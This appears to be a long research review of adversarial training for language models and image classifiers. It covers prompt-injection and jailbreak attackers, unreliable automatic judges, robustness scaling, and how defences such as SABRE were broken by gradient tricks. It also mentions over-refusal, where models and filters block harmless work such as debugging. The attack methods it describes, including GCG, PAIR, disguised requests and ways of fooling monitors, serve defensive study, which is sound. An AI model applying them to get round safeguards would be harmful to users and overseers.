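PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer and collected far more attacks, but training on its attacks did not produce a clearly better defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith's attacks gave slightly worse results than RL-Hammer's with both kinds of training. Most of these gaps are only a few tasks out of 40 and could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that more successful attacks make better training data.

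He et al. suspected that the attackers kept rewording the same few tricks. They had a language model describe how each collected attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a short list of strategies, and rated from 0 to 1 how fully that list explained a set of attacks the attacker had never seen. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or declined slowly. Their own attacker, which earns a reward for successful attacks that the current list does not explain, reached about 0.60.

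Training on this more varied collection gave the lowest attack success rates for both models and both kinds of training. The complete method, which also changes how the defender learns, cut the success rate of the strongest attack on the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, from 92.5% to 10%. The model still completed 49.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 50.5% before, so it did not become robust by abandoning them.

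That is real progress against unseen attacks, and it favours the optimistic view. However, the 10% success rate represents only four successes in 40 tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The attackers also had no instructions aimed at this particular defence, and they were not very strong against some models. The best search succeeded on only 17.5% of tasks against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, and on 12.5% against a version of Meta SecAlign, a defence that Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The two tests used different set-ups, but the contrast shows why a low success rate may not indicate robustness when the attack barely works without a defence.

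Other researchers have found more reason to expect transfer. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that adversarial training often fails on newly developed jailbreaks. According to the paper's project page, most jailbreaks nevertheless reuse a common set of skills, and combinations of known skills can largely reconstruct attacks that the team had held back. Training on varied combinations of these skills protected models against unseen jailbreaks. If future attacks are mostly recombinations, a finite training set could cover many of them. However, the evidence comes from existing jailbreaks, and a defence that stops recombinations gives attackers a reason to invent other kinds of attack.

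*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports even broader transfer from a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. A version trained only on undisguised harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, and adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this to 96.6%. If these figures hold, robustness carried over to attacks absent from training, but training on more kinds of attack hardly improved it. The average can also be high even if one family of attacks often succeeds, and an attacker would use that family.

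*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for several categories of a single type of jailbreak. Training a model to refuse three categories made it more vulnerable to most of the others. The paper concludes that the model had learned surface patterns instead of the underlying idea. It also links the failure to the style of refusal used in training, so a better style might have avoided some of the added vulnerability.

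The benchmark by Jain and colleagues suggests that the findings conflict because a model's robustness depends on the type of attack. On one task, Opus gave away a secret in 38 of 60 contests and Gemini in 12. On another, Gemini accepted a forged instruction in 47 of 60 contests, while Opus never did. Telling the defenders to trust the original task over later additions reduced successful attacks from 13 and 10 out of 45 to none on two tasks where attackers rely on false authority. On the task with the secret, attackers still succeeded in 18 of 45 contests, the same number as without the instruction.

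That change was made to the instructions rather than through training, but the same pattern would explain much of the evidence from training. Protection spreads to attacks that exploit the same weakness in different words, and much less reliably to attacks that exploit a different weakness. If this is right, a developer needs examples of every weakness rather than every wording. That is a smaller task than pessimists fear, but nobody knows how many weaknesses there are.

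### How far the scores can be trusted

All these comparisons depend on how attacks are judged to have succeeded. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent the same 250 prompts to seven open models and scored the responses with two automatic judges. One checked for stock refusal phrases and very short answers, and the other was a language model that judged the content.

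Llama-3.1-8B had the highest attack success rate of the seven models under the first judge, at 40.8%. Under the second judge, its rate was the second lowest, at 18.4%, and Mistral-7B had the highest, at 62.0%. The results differed partly because the first judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, so it counted refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. At least 49 of the 102 successes counted against Llama-3.1-8B were such refusals, and removing them lowers its rate to about 21%.

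The second judge is not a reliable standard either. Niloy and Rahaman have not validated it against human judgments, it was given only the first 500 characters of each response, and it is Phi-4, one of the seven models under test. It also counted partly harmful answers. Only 8.8% of Mistral-7B's responses were fully harmful. A developer could not tell from these scores which model resists attacks best.

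*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a classifier trained to detect harmful responses with three general language models. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of those it flagged were harmful. One of the language models caught only 6%. For every 100 harmful responses, the classifier would flag about 117 responses as successful attacks, and that language model would flag six or seven.

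Gao also found that putting a single refusal sentence in front of an otherwise unchanged harmful text changed the language-model judges' verdicts 39% to 88% of the time. This matters particularly for adversarial training, because the toward term teaches models to produce refusal sentences. A model that apologises and then complies could look much safer to such a judge than it is.

Using several judges does not solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four automatic judges did only slightly better than chance at classifying responses to attacks when half the responses were harmful. On some topics the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The sample somewhat exaggerates their weakness, because it contains only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which leaves out the obvious refusals.

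*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated jailbreaks by attack success rate alone. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, choices of method could influence the results of its earlier versions, so it was hard to tell whether a difference came from the systems or the procedure. A small change in success rate, scored by one unchecked judge, is therefore weak evidence that robustness has carried over. A rise from 2% to 96% with every attack checked by hand strongly suggests that it has not.

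### How realistic the attackers are

Defenders can fairly object that few attackers have as much time and computing power as the study by Nasr and colleagues assumes. The team assumed large resources on purpose, because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence offers no real security in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

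That standard suits cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has, but it may be too strict for a chatbot. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives each attack of the same type the same number of queries, because real attackers pay for each query and risk detection if they send many suspicious ones. FAR.AI estimates that a random search against the best-defended models would cost more than $14,000, which would already put off many attackers.

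The tests by Jain and colleagues also suggest that attacks succeed less often when the defender can see earlier attempts. On three tasks, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 contests when the defender had this record and in 31 of 54 when it started afresh each time. But an attacker can erase the record by opening a new chat.

The reply that these attacks need a large budget is weaker for the human testers, who had no computing cluster and little information. It also doesn't apply to people who copy a universal jailbreak that someone else found.

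The other reply is that most of the defences came from academic papers, and the study attacked each one on its own. This is a good reason not to apply the 90% figure to products with layered safeguards. But attacks on Model Armor, a commercial product from Google, succeeded more than 90% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues report that combining several guardrails didn't stop their attacks. AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that skilled testers can break a system with layered safeguards.

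### What result would settle the matter

An experiment could test whether training against some kinds of attack makes other kinds harder to find, and by how much, although a failed search can't prove that no working attack exists.

A test of whether robustness carries over would start with two copies of a capable model. Developers put the first through adversarial training in the strict sense, using several kinds of attack and holding out others. They give the second the same fine-tuning without the attacks, adjusted so that both copies refuse the same number of harmless requests. Testers who know the training method, including humans, then attack both copies within a stated budget, and other people check the harmful answers without knowing which copy produced them.

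A useful test would plot attack success against attacker effort, separately for the kinds of attack included in training and the kinds left out. Suppose training makes familiar attacks take 100 times as much effort. If the other kinds then take 80 times as much, the optimists are largely right that robustness carries over, and more variety in training should help further. If they take only a tenth more effort, robustness extends little beyond the training examples. An attacker can then switch to a kind left out of training, and the developer's best hope is safeguards around the model.

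*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) proposes a finer measurement of this carryover. The proposal is to train three small models to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts and test them on 2,999 others, to see how refusals change as prompts get further from the training examples. One difficulty is that distance is measured in the model's own embeddings, where two prompts that exploit the same weakness may lie far apart and two that exploit different weaknesses may lie close together.

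*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences outside the model, such as monitors that approve or block an agent's actions. The attacker knows the defence's policy and optimises against it. Evaluators record how much ordinary work the agent still completes and how often it asks the user for approval, so that a monitor can't score well by blocking everything. The protocol specifies in advance what success and failure would mean.

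A comparable test of adversarial training would have to combine the methods of the two most relevant studies. He et al. trained on varied attacks and tested on unseen ones with a stated budget, but their attackers were not instructed to target the defence. Nasr et al. used informed attackers and human testers and checked the scoring, but did not include a language model trained with the attack running during training.

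## Whether more data and computing power close the gap, and at what cost in accuracy

Developers have more data and computing power every year. The remaining gap could close without new training methods if robustness keeps rising with both, but not if it levels off. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers have tested for years on the same photographs with the same attacks.

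### The standard test for image classifiers

The usual test is AutoAttack, a program that runs four attacks on each image with settings that nobody has to adjust. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it became popular because researchers often measured robustness badly, and experts had advised them to use varied attacks and check that each had run its course. The four attacks are:

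1. Projected gradient descent with a step size that adjusts itself, which raises the network's usual loss.
2. The same search aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss based on the gaps between the network's scores. It still works when a network is so sure of its answer that the usual loss barely changes.
3. A search for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it can fool networks whose gradients mislead the other attacks.

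An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

The scores appear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020. *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* reports that more than 2,000 papers on the subject existed by then, and it was unclear which methods worked. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, which optimises every change against the network under test. This makes it much stronger than a fixed list of attacks, but it isn't adapted to each defence. The maintainers accept this because adaptive evaluations are slow and can't be standardised. Instead, they restrict which kinds of network they admit and lower a score when somebody finds a stronger attack. One network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and fell to 64.20% once testers added attacks built on the network it came from.

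The table shows the best scores on CIFAR-10 over time against an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The figures come from RobustBench's April 2026 list.

| Year | Main change | Clean images correct | Attacked images correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training, for comparison | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
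| 2020 | A larger network and extra data | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The best network's failure rate on a demanding attack test has dropped from 56% to 26%, but each gain has been smaller than the one before. The record seems to stand, as *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the network that set it in 2024 first. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations inside the same network, appeared to beat it with 75.28% accuracy under attack, until a stronger attack cut the score to 73.10%.

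Most of the later gains came with more data, roughly as the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers used generative models to produce millions of similar images. Harder tasks remain much further from solved. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object instead of ten, RobustBench's best score is 42.66%.

### What robustness costs on ordinary images

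Networks that resist attacks usually make more mistakes on photographs that nobody has touched. Developers can adjust this trade-off with a loss called TRADES, which most of the record networks use in some form. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, give it as

min over f of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

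The term ℓ(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and it rewards the correct label. The KL divergence measures how far an attack can move the network's probabilities from their values on the unaltered image, whichever label is correct. The weight β sets how much stability under attack counts relative to labeling the unaltered image correctly. The standard loss of Mądry and colleagues has no such weight, because the network trains only on the attacked image.

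Suppose there are two labels, and a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat". The worst allowed change to the image lowers this to 0.6. With different weights, the network would be more cautious, giving 0.8 on the clean image and 0.7 under attack. With β = 5, the loss is 0.11 + 5 × 0.226 = 1.24 for the confident network and 0.22 + 5 × 0.026 = 0.35 for the cautious one, so training favours the cautious one. With β = 0.5, the losses are 0.22 and 0.24, so training favours the confident one. Across many images, the cautious network will make more mistakes on clean images because some of its probabilities for the correct label will fall below one half.

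Papers on robustness rarely report how accurate a network would have been without adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) works this out for the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the accuracy lost on clean images, in percentage points, for three of the four settings.

| Images and allowed change | All models, compared with a similar ordinary network | All models, compared with the best ordinary network | Ten most robust, compared with the best ordinary network |
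|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 13.1 |

The comparison with a similar network better reflects how much accuracy adversarial training itself loses, although for about half of the models Bunzel had no figure for the same design and used a related one. The comparison with the best network is more relevant to someone choosing a classifier. On CIFAR-10, the record robust network gets 6.3% of clean images wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best ordinary network.

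ImageNet is closer to practical use than CIFAR-10, with larger photographs and 1,000 labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy for four strong robust models on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images. The best of them, Swin-L, labelled 79.7% of clean images and 62.3% of attacked images correctly, though the attacks made changes only half as large as those on CIFAR-10. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0% on clean images.

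Between 2017 and 2024, though, the best CIFAR-10 networks became more accurate on both clean and attacked images, so the trade-off is not fixed. Changing β raises one kind of accuracy at the expense of the other, while more and better data can improve both. A developer can also recover some clean accuracy by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. The highest-ranked combination on RobustBench classifies 95.19% of clean images correctly, 1.5 points more than the record network, but its accuracy under attack is 4 points lower.

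### How robustness grows with computing power

If more resources help, the next thing to know is how much. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. To the best results at each level of computation they fitted the curve

accuracy = C × (FLOPs)^0.01,

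where FLOPs are the arithmetic operations spent on training. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023. A score of 60% would become 61.4%.

Their best network scored 60.14%, and on this curve a score of 71% would take about 16 million times as much computation. Another group reached 71% in the same year, using 50 million synthetic images. It can't have used anything like that much computation, since one large network in the first study already took more than 16 days on four data-centre processors. So the curve shows the effect of adding computation to a recipe with little data, and it is a poor guide to what better recipes can achieve. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves reported that robustness grew much faster with computation when they used synthetic data.

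They also failed to reproduce an earlier result, getting 59.92% with what should have been the same recipe, compared with the 63.58% reported in the original paper. That gap is larger than the margin by which the 2024 record beat the previous one, so small differences between papers deserve little weight.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, built the amount and quality of data into the formula. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of different quality, and fitted the loss as

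L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. (This β is an exponent, not the weight in TRADES.) A larger network shrinks A/N^α and more images shrink B/D^β, but neither changes E. L is a TRADES loss, so it combines errors on clean and attacked images.

In a fuller version, B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Poorer images raise E, so the loss levels off at a higher value no matter how many the developer adds. With good images, developers make the best use of more computation by expanding the network and the data at about the same rate. Doubling the computation calls for about 1.4 times as many parameters and images.

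The formula was useful within the range where Bartoldson and colleagues could check it. It implied that the 2023 networks were too large for the amount of data they had. The team then used the same total computation to train a network with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for its predecessor. With a larger budget, they set the record of 73.71%.

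The forecast for much larger training runs is discouraging. That record took somewhat more than 10^21 operations, partly because, with the attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training. With 10^25 operations, thousands of times as many, and synthetic images indistinguishable from real ones, the predicted loss is 0.53. Of this, 0.48 is E, the loss that more data and computing power cannot remove. Predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

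These numbers are uncertain because the constants were fitted to runs many powers of ten below 10^30, and a slightly different formula put E at 0.52 instead of 0.48. The estimate also assumes today's networks and training methods, and changes in method have moved the record several times. Still, two teams with different formulas both conclude that computing power alone won't solve even this small problem. The curve of Debenedetti and colleagues keeps climbing very slowly with no ceiling, while that of Bartoldson and colleagues levels off.

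### When the attacked image no longer fits its label

A ceiling of 90% could mean that some images will always fool a network, or that some of the test's answers are wrong. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their own team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked test images that their record-setting network had misclassified.

The three people labelled about 64% of these images correctly. Assuming they would also have correctly labelled the 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. So roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked to people like the objects named in their labels. Low resolution explains only part of this, because the three people did about 25% worse on the attacked images than on the originals.

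The team also made a stricter count to allow for lucky guesses, in which an image was valid only if one person was right with high confidence or at least two of the four judges (three people and GPT-4) were right. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the full test. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

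If a change of 8/255 can make a blurry horse look like another animal to people, the changed picture is no longer an adversarial example. A network that labels it as the other animal is correct, but the test counts that answer as an error. A perfect score on this test is therefore neither possible nor desirable. For images this small, the perturbation set includes changes that it shouldn't.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%, but it also raises the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network trails people by about 17 points either way, and 72% of its failures are on images that remain valid. The study lowers the accuracy ceiling to about 90% but doesn't explain most of the gap between that ceiling and the network's score. It also doesn't support attributing the ceiling to high-dimensional geometry, since wrong labels would produce the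 same ceiling.

The human figure is rough and may be too high, because all three people worked on the study and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

Even a network that matched people on this test might classify other images quite differently, because stability under small changes to each photograph doesn't ensure that the decision boundary lies where people would put it. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each of the four models agreed with people about half the time. The average has to be 50%, since exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each person's choice, but the similar scores show that none of the four was consistently closer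 to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

### Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Researchers have not agreed on which changes an attacker may make to a language model's input, so they have no single measure of robust accuracy to plot against computing power. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) instead turned language models into classifiers that decide, for example, whether an email is spam or a film review is positive. An attack adds a few tokens to the text and succeeds if it makes a correct answer wrong. Using classification let them compare models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, even though most could not hold a useful conversation.

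Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack. In a task comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. But when Howe and colleagues gave harmful requests to safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5, each larger model resisted better than the one before. They suspect that larger models learn more from the same safety training.

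Niloy and Rahaman reached a more negative conclusion from seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reporting that size does not significantly predict robustness. The correlation between size and attack success was −0.64 (p = 0.12), which is fairly strong and points towards larger models being safer. With seven models, it would need to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant, so the sample is too small to show that size has no effect. Other differences can outweigh size, since attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 30.8% against a Llama model less than half as large. The models also came from five companies with different safety training, so they differed in more than size.

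In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) held the company and the training method constant and measured the attacker's computation in trillions of operations. They attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5 with GCG, with PAIR, and with a simple attack that picks from eight ready-made disguises, such as a role-play or an encoding. Each attack had ten steps.

| Parameters | GCG success | PAIR success | Ready-made success | Computation for 50% success, GCG | Computation for 50% success, ready-made |
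|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% | 174 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% | 400 | 23 |

Breaking the largest model half the time with GCG took 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest, but most of that increase comes from the model's size. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so running it takes about 14 times as much computation, which leaves a factor of only about 1.4 for its being harder to fool. The attack also ran for only ten steps, while GCG commonly runs for 500. Size hardly helped against the ready-made disguises, which still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model. An attacker who has the choice will use them because they take less computation.

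Further training can even undo protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues followed Tulu 3, an open model released after each stage of its training. The ready-made disguises succeeded on 50% of requests after the model learned from example answers, and on 90% after two later stages that improved it in other ways. Training aimed at safety gave mixed results. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Whether more computation makes a model safer therefore depends partly on what the training rewards.

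### Attack and defence with growing budgets

A developer who doubles the budget for adversarial training has to expect attackers' budgets to grow too. Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers against GCG in repeated rounds and measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of training.

When the computing power used for attack and defence is plotted on logarithmic scales, the results for each model fall roughly on a line, and its slope shows which side gains. At a slope of 1, doubling the computing power used for defence forces the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 for every model studied. At a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a developer who uses 100 times as much computing power for training makes the attack require only ten times as much. If the attacker also uses 100 times as much, they have ten times what the attack requires,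 and the success rate goes up.

A larger model needs fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but processing each one takes so much more computation that the total is higher. Attacking a larger model also takes more computation from the start. As models grew, the attacker's advantage shrank, and Howe and colleagues suggest that a large enough model might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. Larger models' robustness also often transferred better to attacks that differed from those in training.

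This is the most encouraging scaling result for language models, but it's a projection from classifiers attacked with added tokens. A suffix that flips a spam label is very different from a jailbreak that someone writes by hand. The comparison also ignores that the developer trains the model once for all users, while each attacker has to run a new search unless they can share a universal jailbreak. A slope below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily put the defender at a disadvantage.

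Computing power can also be used when a model answers, instead of during training. Howe and colleagues cite Zaremba and others, who suggested in 2025 that letting a model compute for longer before it answers can reliably improve its robustness. The extra computation can let the model work out the intent behind a disguised request, which would help against the simple rewordings that have worked on so many models. But harmless requests may all need the extra computation too, because the model can't tell in advance which requests are disguised. And if the policy is ambiguous or the model has misinterpreted it, computing for longer may only make the model more confident in a wrong answer.

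### Over-refusal as the price for language models

When a language model refuses harmless requests, that is the equivalent of a classifier losing accuracy. The loss has been large in research models. Continuous and distributional adversarial training each cut Llama3-8B's compliance with borderline harmless requests by about 20 points.

Deployed models seem to lose less usefulness, at least by their developers' own figures. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused far fewer benign requests than GPT-5.5 and did only slightly worse on severe ones. The gain is large for so small a loss, so better training or data may have improved the trade-off itself, as happened with images. But OpenAI chose the requests, and tests of the model's own refusals don't count what separate classifiers block afterwards. In cybersecurity that can be a lot, as with Claude Fable 5, and these blocks also harm users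 when they interrupt legitimate work such as debugging.

To show that scale improves robustness, a study has to compare models at the same rate of over-refusal. Otherwise, larger models could appear more robust just because they were trained to refuse more requests.

### Which scaling result would decide between the views

The most useful measurement would be the slope that Howe and colleagues found, but for conversational models and kinds of attack left out of training. Evaluators would give several sizes of one model family increasing amounts of adversarial training, tune them all to refuse harmless requests at the same rate, and record how much effort a jailbreak takes.

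If the slope for those unfamiliar attacks rose above 1 as models grew, the optimists would be right in the way that matters, because developers could outspend attackers. If it stayed near zero, extra training would barely help against new kinds of attack. People who rely on safeguards around the model could accept a slope well below 1, provided an attack was already expensive enough to deter most potential attackers.

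The pessimistic view instead predicts that the attack success rate will fall and then level off, however much training the developer adds. Finding such a floor wouldn't by itself confirm that view. With images, the predicted ceiling of 90% on robust accuracy leaves a floor of about 10% for successful attacks, but people couldn't label many of the attacked pictures that fooled the record network either. The language-model equivalent would be requests that reasonable people disagree about answering. Someone would have to read the jailbreaks that survive the most training and check whether the answers are clearly harmful. If they are, the floor is a real weakness, but if most are borderline, it reflects an unclear policy, which more training can't fix.

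Experiments on small models can't show whether more data and computing power close the gap, because a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests to begin with has no robustness to measure. In the tests by Howe and colleagues, only the versions of Qwen2.5 with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. Useful experiments therefore need models from that size up to the largest, and few organisations outside the big developers can afford to train even one of the largest models, let alone a whole series.

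## Whether the record with image classifiers predicts the record with language models

Because there are few large experiments to go on, researchers often argue about language models from the record with image classifiers. They have published defences for image classifiers for more than a decade, and most failed once somebody attacked them properly. Some of the people who broke those defences now study language models and expect defences there to fail too. Whether they are right depends on why the image defences failed and whether the same cause applies to language models.

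### A decade of broken image defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness even against an attacker who has the network's weights. Seven of the defences disrupted the gradient that an attack follows but did not remove the adversarial examples.

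Rounding is a simple way to make a gradient useless to an attacker. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 before passing the image to the network. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 4/7, or 0.57, and so does a pixel at 0.521. Such a small change doesn't affect the network's input, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent stays where it started. But lowering the pixel by the permitted 8/255 takes it to 0.489, which rounds to 3/7, or 0.43. The network's input then changes by 0.14, more than four times the change the attacker made.

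Athalye and his co-authors got around this with a trick for defences g that return roughly what they receive, so that g(x) ≈ x. The attack runs the image through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if the defence had returned the image unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough to guide the search to an adversarial example. For defences that add randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

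Six of the seven defences, when tested on their own against these attacks, classified between 0% and 9% of images correctly. The seventh classified 55% correctly, so Athalye and colleagues counted it as partly broken. The two defences that left the gradient intact were both forms of adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues still classified 47% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its published claims held up.

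After that, more researchers designed attacks against their own defences before publishing, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 further defences from three leading conferences, although the developers had tried such adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

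Defenses that added components to an image classifier usually failed completely, but adversarial training kept a modest robustness that later teams improved with more data. People who cite this record as a warning tend to mention only the failures.

### One changed character

Nicholas Carlini, who worked on both studies, described testing one defence in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to AI alignment researchers. A leading security conference had published the defence that year, and Carlini ran the authors' code. The classifier labelled 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The authors' own attack should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy on a sample of images rose to 100%. Carlini reasoned that reversing the direction of the attack's search should lower it. He did this by changing one character in the test code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

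The details match SABRE, a defence that Carlini broke in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024). SABRE filters each image before an adversarially trained network classifies it. Changing one line of the original code cut its accuracy under attack to 0%. Its developers then released three revised versions, one after another, and a similarly small edit broke each of them on CIFAR-10. One version rounded pixels to eight levels, as in the example above, and Carlini switched the rounding off while searching for attacks. The single character that broke the last version was a minus sign. It cut accuracy to 4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing, and Carlini could only speculate about why that version's gradients pointed the wrong way.

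SABRE's paper reported an accuracy of about 93% against an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5. A reader could have spotted the problem without running any code, because changes that large can turn any picture solid grey, and then no classifier can do better than guess. The SABRE team replied that this expectation was sound in theory, but that nothing guarantees an attack will find such a change. That is true, and it means the 93% measured how weak the attack was. The team also said they had taken an "adaptive" attack to mean the best of several existing attacks, and had left attacks designed against SABRE to future work.

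Carlini acknowledges that this is one anecdote, and to be fair to the field he also showed its best scores over time, which had begun to level off. He is worried because image robustness is the problem researchers understand best. They have written some 9,000 papers on it, and he says he can check a new image defence in two days. He doesn't think anyone knows how to do that for a language model.

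### The case that language models will repeat the record

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, blame the failures largely on research habits. They say researchers pursued better benchmark numbers, tested carelessly, and published defences that often failed against standard attacks already available. Their co-authors Xhonneux and Günnemann helped develop continuous adversarial training, so the warning comes partly from people who build defences for language models.

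Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models make the problem itself harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their paper, published by the International Conference on Machine Learning, revises one from 2025. Its new subtitle declares that adversarial machine learning for language models "is not making any progress", but in the text they warn only that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress, and they allow that newer models may well be harder to attack than older ones. They defend a narrower claim than the subtitle, that developers have reduced ordinary failures but have barely improved robustness against the worst attack.

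Their argument about definitions is the strongest part, because both training and proof depend on them. Schwinn and colleagues write the worst-case change in a model's output as

δ*(x) = max over x̃ in C(x) of d(f(x), f(x̃)),

where C(x) contains the permitted versions of input x and d measures how far two outputs differ. Any attack that works shows that δ* is at least so large. A mathematical proof can show that it is at most so large, and the truth lies between the two.

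For the linear cat classifier with 500 weights, such a proof is easy. No permitted change lowers the score of 0.8 by more than 0.31, so the classifier still labels the picture a cat, even under permitted changes that nobody has tried. For deep networks, the lower and upper limits are usually far apart, and proofs have mostly not scaled to large datasets, but researchers can at least state what they are trying to prove.

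For jailbreaks, nobody has defined either the set of permitted texts C(x) or a measure d that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. If a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the model produces harmful text, but hardly anyone would count this as a vulnerability. People who are not experts in a subject also struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

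Training has the same gap. The inner maximisation can't search for harmfulness directly, so developers have it raise the probability of one particular harmful answer as a proxy.

Robustness is also harder to test in language models than in image classifiers. An attack that can change an image without limit should always succeed, so if it fails, the researcher knows the attack is faulty. Automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit on the text they may use, so the same check can't distinguish a robust model from a weak attack. People still find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss. When a company updates a closed model and an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the company trained the model better or just added a filter.

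Schwinn and colleagues doubted that outsiders would expose flaws in many language-model defences, as they had in more than 50 image defences, because attacks on language models take so much computing power and manual effort. Bad defences would then survive because nobody would break them. Within months, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues were too pessimistic about whether anyone would do the work, but perhaps right about the resources it requires. Nasr's team drew on three large AI companies and several hundred human testers, and few university groups could repeat that for each new paper.

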